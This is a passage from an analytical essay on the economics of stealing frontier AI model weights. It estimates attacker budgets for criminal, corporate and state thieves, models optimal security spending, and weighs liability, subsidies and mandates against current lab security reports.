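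A state might make several attempts to improve its odds. If each attempt costs $5 million and independently has a one in five chance of success, five attempts cost $25 million and give a 67% chance that at least one will succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, because a developer that discovers one will probably look for others. But the total cost is still far below $1 billion.

A shortage of skilled operators may limit an agency more than money does. In 2011 GENIE had active implants on 68,975 machines but made full use of only 8,448, about 12%, because it had too few people to operate them. More money doesn't quickly produce more skilled operators, and a state can't easily recruit them abroad for secret work. According to RAND, the FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. That would make the shortage less severe there, though probably few of them can carry out the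 hardest operations.

Automation weakens this argument. By 2013 the NSA was already introducing TURBINE, a system to manage potentially millions of implants with less human help. AI models that are good at hacking could go much further. Dean forecasts that by August 2027 the best models could do as much in a working day as 250 top hackers. If anything like that happens, an agency could attack more targets at once, but each attack would also cost less, so its spending on attacking any one developer could go up or down.

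States need the same people for other targets. The leaked budget lists Iran, North Korea, China and Russia as the most difficult targets, and GENIE's operators also had to look for suspected terrorists in several countries. A state that moves its best team to an AI company gives up whatever that team would have collected elsewhere. If the team would otherwise produce intelligence worth $40 million after expenses, an AI theft that costs $10 million in wages and equipment has a real cost of $50 million, although only $10 million appears in the accounts. The lost intelligence makes a state less likely to attack, and it means that spending understates how much the state wanted the model.

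The sceptical case is therefore strongest while security is weak. As developers improve security, cheap attempts stop working, and a state that still wants the model has to spend more. For example, a state might be willing to pay up to $500 million for a one in five chance of stealing the model. If a developer raises the price of that chance from $5 million to $50 million, the state will spend ten times as much. It will stop spending only when the price passes $500 million. A developer that learned of a $5 million attack could infer that the attacker expected to gain at least that much, but not how much more it would have been willing to pay.

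## A worked calculation for a criminal group, a rival firm and a state

An analyst who can't observe an attacker's spending limit can still estimate it from its parts. Suppose a developer has just released the best model in the world, which took 10^26 operations to train and whose final run cost about $160 million. A criminal group, a rival firm and a state each consider stealing it.

The table gives a low, middle and high case for each attacker. The low case uses the assumptions that make the theft least attractive, including the highest risk cost. Value in use is the difference between the two monthly gains, multiplied by the number of useful months. The break-even budget is *pV − R*.

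| Low / middle / high, in millions of dollars | Criminal group | Rival firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly gain with the stolen model, after running costs | 0.2 / 0.5 / 2 | 20 / 25 / 40 | 40 / 300 / 1,000 |
| Monthly gain with the best substitute | 0.18 / 0.4 / 1 | 18 / 15 / 10 | 10 / 100 / 250 |
| Useful months | 2 / 5 / 8 | 2 / 5 / 12 | 2 / 5 / 12 |
| Value in use (*V*) | 0.04 / 0.5 / 8 | 4 / 50 / 360 | 60 / 1,000 / 9,000 |
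| Chance of success (*p*) | 1% / 5% / 20% | 5% / 20% / 50% | 5% / 20% / 50% |
| Risk cost (*R*) | 0.25 / 0.125 / 0.025 | 61 / 2 / 1 | 1,550 / 95 / 50 |
| Break-even budget | none / none / 1.6 | none / 8 / 179 | none / 105 / 4,450 |

"None" means the risk cost is larger than the expected gain. In the middle cases, the theft isn't worth attempting for the gang, but the firm could spend up to $8 million and the state up to $105 million. These sums exclude the harm a theft does to anyone other than the attacker.

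The gang's figures apply if it uses the model itself. If it sold the model instead, with the same 5% chance of success and $125,000 risk cost, the theft would be worth considering at any sale price above $2.5 million. At the $100 million that Banerjee guesses a country might pay, the gang could spend up to $4.9 million on the theft. Criminals' incentive to steal weights therefore depends mostly on having a buyer.

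### Where the inputs come from

The monthly gains are assumptions, and only the difference between them affects the result. For the firm, the low difference of $2 million a month is close to what Hytera earned from Motorola's radio technology, about $29 million a year. The middle difference of $10 million is a little less than MiniMax spends on research computing each month, and the high difference of $30 million is about what MiniMax and Z.ai together spend on it. The low case also assumes that the firm can distil a good imitation.

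For the state, each difference is one month's spending on a research programme. The low figure matches the combined spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, and the high figure matches OpenAI's $9 billion a year. The middle figure assumes $2.4 billion a year, a number picked from between the two.

There is no comparable evidence for the gang, but *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a paper on how criminals make money from software flaws, suggests a rough check. It calculates an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. A gang that uses an open-weight model to make $400 from each of 1,000 victims a month earns $400,000. If a stolen model let it reach 1,250 victims, it would earn $500,000, as in the middle case.

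The useful months are the lead times minus an assumed two-month delay. For the gang, the lead times of four and seven months match the range AISI measured for hacking, and the ten-month lead comes from the private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models*. The firm and the state might be Chinese, so the gap between American and Chinese models is a better guide for them. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

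Running costs affect the value of stolen weights less than they seem to. If Ord is right that models will use far more computing per answer, stolen weights will be less profitable to use, but he points out that open-weight models will also become less attractive. If running costs rose by $5 million a month for both, the firm's advantage would still be $10 million a month.

If an attacker could build the model itself, *V* can't exceed the cost of doing so. The firm's high case therefore holds only if building the model would cost it more than $360 million, which is possible if it uses its chips inefficiently. The state's $9 billion is well above $3.3 billion, the highest estimate for full development, so it applies only to a state that can't get the chips or people it needs.

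The chances of success in the table are guesses, and they have the weakest support of any input. RAND's feasibility scores don't fit here because they rate one method of attack at a time, against an average technology company with only basic (SL1) protection. They also count an attack as successful even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. An operation that needs three such steps, each with a 60% chance of success, succeeds only 22% of the time.

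The risk costs come from the earlier examples. For the rival firm, the cost is $61 million if it is a large exporter and $2 million if it sells only at home. For the state, the cost is $1.55 billion if the victim's government treats the theft as an attack on national security and $50 million if the state loses only tools and access.

### The best amount to spend

The table treats the chance of success as fixed, but attackers can usually improve it by spending more, with each extra dollar helping less than the one before. A simple curve with this shape is

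*p = 1 − e^(−C/k)*

where *k* measures how expensive the target is to break into. Spending *k* buys a 63% chance of success, and spending twice as much buys 86%. If each attempt costs $5 million and has an independent one in five chance, *k* is about $22 million.

The attacker's expected profit is then *V(1 − e^(−C/k)) − C − R*. It is highest when one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of expected gain, which happens when *(V/k)e^(−C/k) = 1*. Solving for *C* gives the best amount to spend:

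*C = k × ln(V/k)*

With *V* at $1 billion and *k* at $20 million, *V/k* is 50. Its natural logarithm is about 3.9, so the best spending is about $78 million. That buys a 98% chance of success and an expected gain of $980 million, which is also the break-even budget before risk cost. A state could spend twelve times the $78 million without expecting a loss, but it would waste most of the money. For example, raising spending from $78 million to $100 million would add $13 million to the expected gain at a cost of $22 million.

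A fixed risk cost affects whether to attack, but not the best amount to spend on an attack. If larger operations are riskier, the best amount falls. If every dollar spent also added a dollar of expected punishment, the best amount would be $64 million.

A 98% chance of success is hard to believe, because failed attempts alert the developer and money can't remove some obstacles. If *P* is the highest chance of success at any level of spending, the best amount to spend becomes *k × ln(PV/k)*. With *P* at 20%, the state should spend $46 million for an 18% chance. That is less than half of the $105 million ceiling in the table, and the state gains $39 million on average after subtracting its spending and risk cost.

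*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) contains a model with the same curve. The attacker makes independent attempts, each costing *c* and succeeding with probability *s*, which is equivalent to setting *k* to *c ÷ −ln(1 − s)*. Ebel and Mitra adapted the model from a Cold War model of weapons deployment developed at RAND in about 1951. They prove that the attacker's best spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the potential gain. For a $1 billion prize, the maximum is $368 million.

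Their result rests on the same assumptions, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real attackers behave this way. Ebel and Mitra note that real costs are probably not proportional to effort and include large fixed costs.

Criminals in particular don't seem to adjust their spending so finely. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that the ready-made attack kits behind millions of attacks have contained only three or four exploits each in recent years, and that attackers reuse the same exploits for almost two years. Gangs that work this way look for victims their existing tools work on. The formula probably better describes a state that has already chosen its target.

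### What better security does

Better security raises *k*. For a $1 billion prize, the effect on the attacker is as follows.

| *k* | Best spending | Chance of success | Expected profit before risk cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $7 million | 99.9% | $992 million |
| $20 million | $78 million | 98% | $902 million |
| $100 million | $230 million | 90% | $670 million |
| $368 million | $368 million | 63% | $264 million |
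| $600 million | $306 million | 40% | $94 million |
| $900 million | $95 million | 10% | $5 million |
| $1 billion or more | None | 0% | None |

As security improves, the attacker at first spends more to overcome it, then less, and finally gives up. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching that last point the "Price of Deterrence". A risk cost makes the attacker give up at a lower level of security. With *R* at $95 million, the state gives up when *k* is just under $600 million, and its spending drops from over $300 million to nothing.

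Better security always makes theft less likely, but it may still be poor value if it stops short of deterrence, because the attacker's extra effort cancels part of the benefit. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, with a $100,000 prize and attempts that cost $10,000 each, the defender should either pay for full deterrence or spend nothing. Spending nothing is better only when each attempt starts with more than about an 80% chance of success. Full deterrence is the best choice if the defender's potential loss is large enough compared with the attacker's gain.

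Deterrence may be harder when attackers use AI. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models attackers whose AI both strengthens their attacks and wears down the defender's systems, so that more defence gives them more to wear down. If the systems wear down slowly, the attacker gives up at a moderate level of defence. At a medium rate, the attacker's spending rises and then falls, much as in the table. If they wear down fast, the attacker keeps investing heavily and both sides end up in a costly stalemate. The model is theoretical, so a developer can't use it to determine which of these outcomes to expect.

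### What moves the answer most

This table starts from the middle cases, with ceilings of $8 million for the firm and $105 million for the state, and changes one input at a time to its low or high value.

| Input changed | Firm: low value | Firm: high value | State: low value | State: high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly advantage over the substitute | $0 | $28 million | None | $655 million |
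| Useful months | $2 million | $22 million | None | $385 million |
| Chance of success | $0.5 million | $23 million | None | $405 million |
| Risk cost | None | $9 million | None | $150 million |

The monthly advantage has the largest effect on the high side, and it depends heavily on what the substitute earns. If the firm's substitute earned $20 million a month instead of $15 million, the advantage would halve and the ceiling would drop from $8 million to $3 million. Risk cost hardly matters when it is low but can rule out an attack when it is high. For the state, any one of the four low values makes the theft a bad investment.

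The timing of the theft matters almost as much. If the state stole the model three months before release, it would have eight useful months instead of five, and its ceiling would rise from $105 million to $225 million.

The full ranges are very wide because the uncertainties multiply. Between the low and high cases, the state's monthly advantage varies 25-fold, the number of useful months sixfold and the chance of success tenfold. Together, these make the expected gain vary 1,500-fold, from $3 million to $4.5 billion.

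The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their high or low extremes at once. If they vary independently, and each range covers 90% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the expected gain spans a factor of about 80 for the state, 50 for the firm and 170 for the gang. In the lower part of each range, the risk cost exceeds the expected gain, so the attacker would not attack. The state's high case is especially doubtful, because a country that spends as much on research as OpenAI is unlikely to be 14 months behind.

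Using only the middle figures would hide this uncertainty. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper on why we see no sign of aliens, gives an extreme example. It multiplies nine uncertain factors, each with a best guess of 0.1, to get one in a billion. Ignoring the uncertainty around those guesses makes an empty galaxy look almost impossible, understating its probability by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

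The errors here are smaller but similar. Suppose an analyst thinks the state's monthly advantage is equally likely to be $30 million, $200 million or $750 million. The ceiling on the state's spending is then zero, $105 million or $655 million. Reporting only $105 million would leave out a one in three chance that the state won't attack and a one in three chance that it could spend about six times as much.

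### Comparison with RAND's classes

The gang's high figure of $1.6 million is close to RAND's $1 million limit for a criminal syndicate (OC3). The firm's middle figure of $8 million is an OC4 budget, but the firm lacks that class's other resources.

The state's figures fit less well. Its middle ceiling of $105 million is about ten times the OC4 limit and a tenth of the $1 billion OC5 limit, and its best spending of $46 million to $78 million also falls between the two. The ceiling passes $1 billion only if at least two of the monthly advantage, the useful months and the chance of success are at their high values. An OC5 operation against a newly released model is therefore possible but needs unusual circumstances, such as a state far behind the frontier with a very large research programme.

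RAND's security levels can also be converted into values of *k*. RAND defines SL4 as a system that can "likely thwart most standard operations" by leading state hackers. If that means a $10 million operation has at most a one-in-five chance of success, *k* is at least $45 million. The same reasoning gives $4.5 million for SL3 and $4.5 billion for SL5.

At SL4, the firm with $50 million to gain would expect a profit of $0.3 million from its best attack, less than its $2 million risk cost, so it would not attack. A state with $1 billion to gain would spend $139 million, fourteen times the budget that SL4 is meant to withstand, and would probably succeed unless it met an obstacle that money couldn't overcome. SL5 would deter the state completely. A developer that chooses a security level based only on the type of attacker could therefore be badly underprotected if its model is unusually valuable.

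### Signs of a bad estimate

Six common mistakes would each change the firm's $8 million ceiling, or what an analyst concludes from it.

| Mistake | Result for the firm |
|---|---|
| Using the $160 million training cost as the value | $30 million |
| Using one value for all buyers, such as the state's $1 billion | $198 million |
| Ignoring the substitute | $23 million |
| Ignoring the two-month delay | $12 million |
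| Using the developer's $20 million loss as the thief's gain | $2 million |
| Reading the ceiling as a forecast | A prediction of $8 million for an operation that costs $3 million |

The developer's loss gives too low an answer here, but it can also be far too high, as TriZetto's was.

The first mistake has appeared in published research. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of AI models that thieves could copy from phone apps, estimates that a thief could save $772,040 in research and development. It calls this estimate conservative, although it bases engineers' pay on public information from large AI companies. The study also mentions that a thief might otherwise have paid a licence fee. If a licence cost $50,000, the theft would be worth at most $50,000 to a thief who could have bought one.

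## The developer's loss compared with society's loss

A developer can estimate an attacker's budget correctly and still spend too little on security from society's point of view, because its own losses don't include the harm that the thief does to other people with the model.

### Who bears which losses

A developer loses far more money when a competitor gets its model weights, or an extortionist publishes them, than when an intelligence service uses them in secret. Developers may therefore have the least financial reason to prevent the thefts with the most serious military consequences.

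Theft of a model harms people other than the developer through misuse, military use and a tighter race between countries. A thief can use the model against people who have never dealt with the developer. A country that catches up by theft also pressures the leaders to move faster and test less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks companies, OpenAI in particular, push harder when they are behind.

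Encryption is a recent example of how much the developer's loss can differ from society's. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. An adversary that stole those discoveries might be able to read huge amounts of sensitive data, including messages it has already collected. Most of the loss would fall on the people and governments whose data it read.

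Some of the developer's loss isn't a loss to society. If a thief's competing product forces the developer to cut prices, its customers keep the money, as TriZetto's customers did. Adding the developer's lost revenue to the harm to others will therefore overstate the loss to society.

Companies also have to answer to investors. Johnson (2026), in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*, notes that Anthropic has called out-of-control AI a threat to the world, but that the company's share-offering documents suggest profit will also shape its decisions. That is normal for a company, and it means good intentions alone probably won't close a large gap between the developer's loss and society's.

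### The 37% rule

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of how much a company should spend on security. If a breach would cost the company *L*, and the chance of one is *v* with no additional spending, the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* more on security lowers the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company should stop when one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

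Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad classes of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds *vL ÷ e*, or roughly 37% of the expected loss, *vL*. *Investing in Cybersecurity* restates the rule and credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending it to many other curves.

One of the original classes has the same shape as the attacker's curve in the worked calculation. If the chance of a breach after spending *z* is *v × e^(−z/g)*, where *g* measures how expensive it is to improve security, the total cost to the company is

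*vL × e^(−z/g) + z*

This is lowest at *z = g × ln(vL/g)*. If *g* is very small, a little spending is enough. If *g* is larger than *vL*, extra security isn't worth the money. The best amount to spend is highest when *g* is *vL ÷ e*, and that amount is also *vL ÷ e*.

Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of a theft that would cost it $2 billion, about 6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the developer should spend at most $37 million a year to prevent it.

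In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended the model to externalities, which are costs that fall on other people. The 37% limit then applies to everyone's expected loss combined. If the theft would cost society ten times as much as it costs the developer, the expected loss is $1 billion a year and the limit is $370 million.

These are ceilings, and the best amount can be much lower. The table shows how it changes with the cost of improving security.

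| Cost of improving security (*g*) | Developer's best spending | Society's best spending | Yearly chance of theft at the developer's choice | Yearly chance at society's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $23 million | $46 million | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $37 million | $37 million | $122 million | 1.85% | 0.185% |
| $100 million | None | $230 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| $370 million | None | $368 million | 5% | 1.85% |

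When security is cheap, the developer spends half of what society would want, even though its loss is only a tenth of society's. When security is more expensive, with *g* at $100 million, the developer spends nothing extra and society is left with an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Spending $230 million a year would cut that loss to $100 million, so the developer's choice costs society a net $670 million a year. The gap in spending is therefore likely to be worst for the protections that would stop a capable state, which are expensive.

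Leading developers could easily afford either ceiling. The higher one, $370 million, is less than 1% of what Anthropic would spend in a year on computing and infrastructure at its recent rate. But the cost of security includes the work it slows down. A security measure that made $9 billion of research computing (about OpenAI's total for 2025) 1% less productive would cost $90 million, more than twice the $37 million ceiling, before counting equipment or guards. A developer with the private loss in the example should refuse such a measure, but society should want the developer to accept it if it were effective enough.

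### How much the rule can bear

The tenfold multiple is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. Mowshowitz's review includes an estimate that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 implies hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If that means $200 billion, a stolen model that raised the yearly chance by 0.01 percentage points would do $2 billion of expected harm a year, as much as the developer's whole loss in the example. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so reasonable people can disagree about the multiple by a factor of a hundred.

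Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to roughly estimate the size of the external effects of breaches. No court has yet quantified the harm to third parties from the theft of a frontier model, so this approach can't be used here.

The 37% limit doesn't always hold. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that Willemson and Hausken found exceptions when security doesn't behave as the proofs assume. All-or-nothing protection is a likely exception. If a $90 million programme would prevent the theft entirely and anything cheaper would do nothing, a developer facing an expected loss of $100 million should pay for the programme, even though it costs 90% of that loss.

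This exception matters for state attackers, who may give up only when defences become very strong. The 37% rule is therefore not a sound argument against a programme that would deter a state.

Better security at one developer can also divert an attacker to another, which is one of the complications Farrow and Szanton add to the model. Suppose two companies have equally good AI models and a state attacks whichever is easier to rob, with a 20% chance of success at either. If one company cuts that chance to 5%, the state attacks the other and still has a 20% chance of stealing an equally good model. The first company has protected itself, but society is no safer until the other also improves its security.

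### How well developers protect weights now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. SL3 should keep out criminal syndicates but not a capable state. The companies therefore seem to be about where Dean's 2025 forecast put them, or slightly behind.

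Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, criticised the mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require them to.

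Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, since outside reviewers may miss some controls, though they may also miss weaknesses. Reuters said it could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the appendix on weights in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). According to the summary, Anthropic designed its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, to stop cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard needed to stop those attackers.

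Attackers that are "out of scope" would still face defenses. The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the network and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Any of these could slow a state down or expose it. Anthropic's caveats on six of the ten are redacted in the public version, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls would work.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, because it is adding computing capacity from new providers whose security varies and because attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. In line with the argument about substitutes, it thinks the incentive to steal weights rises as developers close off other ways to get a model's abilities, for instance with stricter customer checks and defences against distillation.

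Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it plans "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

None of this settles whether developers spend too little on security. Economics predicts Neuberger's mismatch, because a company can sincerely believe that a theft would be a disaster for the world and still bear only a small part of the loss itself. It might be spending as much as its private loss justifies.

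### Closing the gap

Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that experts want stronger safeguards, more government oversight and more investment. The model gives some idea of what each could achieve.

Liability would make the developer pay for harm to others, which would raise *L* towards the social cost. In the example, other people bear $18 billion of the $20 billion loss. If they could recover all of it, the developer would have reason to spend as much on security as is worthwhile for society. But victims would have to show that a particular harm came from a stolen model, which would be very hard if the thief was a foreign intelligence service. If they recovered only a tenth, the developer's total loss would be $3.8 billion and its spending ceiling would be about $70 million, compared with $370 million under full recovery.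 Bankruptcy also limits what a company can pay, so liability works worst for the largest disasters.

A law could also weaken liability by shielding developers that follow federal rules. Anthropic (2026) opposes this in its *Advanced AI Framework*, arguing that complying with federal rules shouldn't in itself give a company immunity under state law.

Public funding would instead reduce what the developer pays for security. If society's loss is ten times the developer's, the government would have to pay 90 cents of each dollar spent. The developer would then bear a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the loss, so it would choose society's level of spending. If *g* is $37 million, that level is $122 million, and the taxpayer would pay $110 million and the developer $12 million. The developer would have spent $37 million without the subsidy, so some of the public money would pay for security it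 was going to buy anyway.

Mandates avoid that waste and also deal with attackers who move on to an easier target, because they can bind every leading developer at once. A developer that accepts slower research alone falls behind its competitors, but if a mandate makes all of them accept it, none loses ground to the others. This may be why, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4, a level Anthropic hasn't reached itself. But a regulator has to choose a level of security without knowing the social cost, and can't bind developers in other countries.

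Governments can also offer help that is hard to buy, such as warnings from their own spies about who is planning an attack. This help lowers *g*. If it cut *g* from $100 million to $37 million, the developer in the example would go from spending nothing extra to spending $37 million of its own money.

### When one theft adds little harm

The argument for intervention depends on theft doing a lot of harm to people other than the developer. If open-weight models catch up within four to ten months, much of that harm would have happened anyway, only later. Suppose misuse of a stolen model costs other people $200 million a month until an open-weight model matches it. If that takes five months, the harm is $1 billion. Adding the developer's $2 billion loss gives a social cost of $3 billion and a ceiling of $55 million, not far above the $37 million ceiling based on the developer's loss alone.

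Society's loss can also be smaller than the developer's. If nobody misuses the model, and $1.5 billion of the developer's loss goes to its customers as lower prices, the theft costs society only $0.5 billion. The ceiling on security spending is then $9 million, so a developer that spends $37 million is spending too much from society's point of view. This calculation leaves out any damage to the developer's incentive to develop the next model.

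Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as contested whether the spread of algorithmic insights is good or bad on balance. When a technique spreads, more people can build useful products with it and more researchers can look for its faults. But theft brings these benefits only if the thief shares the technique, so they are a much better defence of publication than of theft. A foreign intelligence service that keeps a stolen technique to itself gains an advantage without letting anyone else use or examine it.

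Evidence on misuse is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors misusing Claude. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Attackers may not need the best model for most of what they do, in which case stealing it would add little. Or Anthropic's safeguards and access limits may have kept out attackers who wanted it, and a theft would remove those barriers.

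The argument that theft adds little is strongest for ordinary writing, coding and mathematics, where free models are already close to the best. It is also fairly strong for everyday cybercrime. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers increasingly worry about cheaper and more efficient models, which criminals can use without stealing them.

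This argument is weaker for the most advanced hacking. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level on the company's own scale, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). Defenders need time to find and repair such flaws before attackers have an equivalent tool. A theft takes away that time, even if attackers would have had a free equivalent a few months later.

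Some harms can't be undone when substitutes arrive. If a stolen model raised the yearly chance of a pandemic by one in ten thousand for only three months, the expected harm would still be $500 million on the earlier assumptions. The encryption discoveries are similar, because replacing an encryption method doesn't protect messages already copied. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their plans for new encryption forward to 2027 and restricted access to the research, but they warned that "American labs are not the only research labs" (Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). If another laboratory is about to make the same discoveries, a theft does less additional damage, and replacing the encryption quickly matters more than keeping the discoveries secret.

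The case for treating theft as a serious social harm is strongest for models that speed up AI research. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic uses a model it calls Model 2 heavily for coding and other internal work and doesn't plan to release it. Outsiders therefore can't rent or distil it. One of Anthropic's tests measures how many of the company's past research problems a model can diagnose. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Anthropic warns in its risk report that an authoritarian government with a self-reinforcing lead in AI could turn that lead into a major scientific and military advantage.

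Mowshowitz writes that it would be "extremely bad" if somebody stole Model 2, and objects that Anthropic still protects its weights only to the ASL-3 standard. But on Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 is only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5. He suspects that this understates its lead, since Anthropic may not have given it the general skills the index measures. If a month is about right, a thief would gain little more from Model 2 than from Mythos 5.
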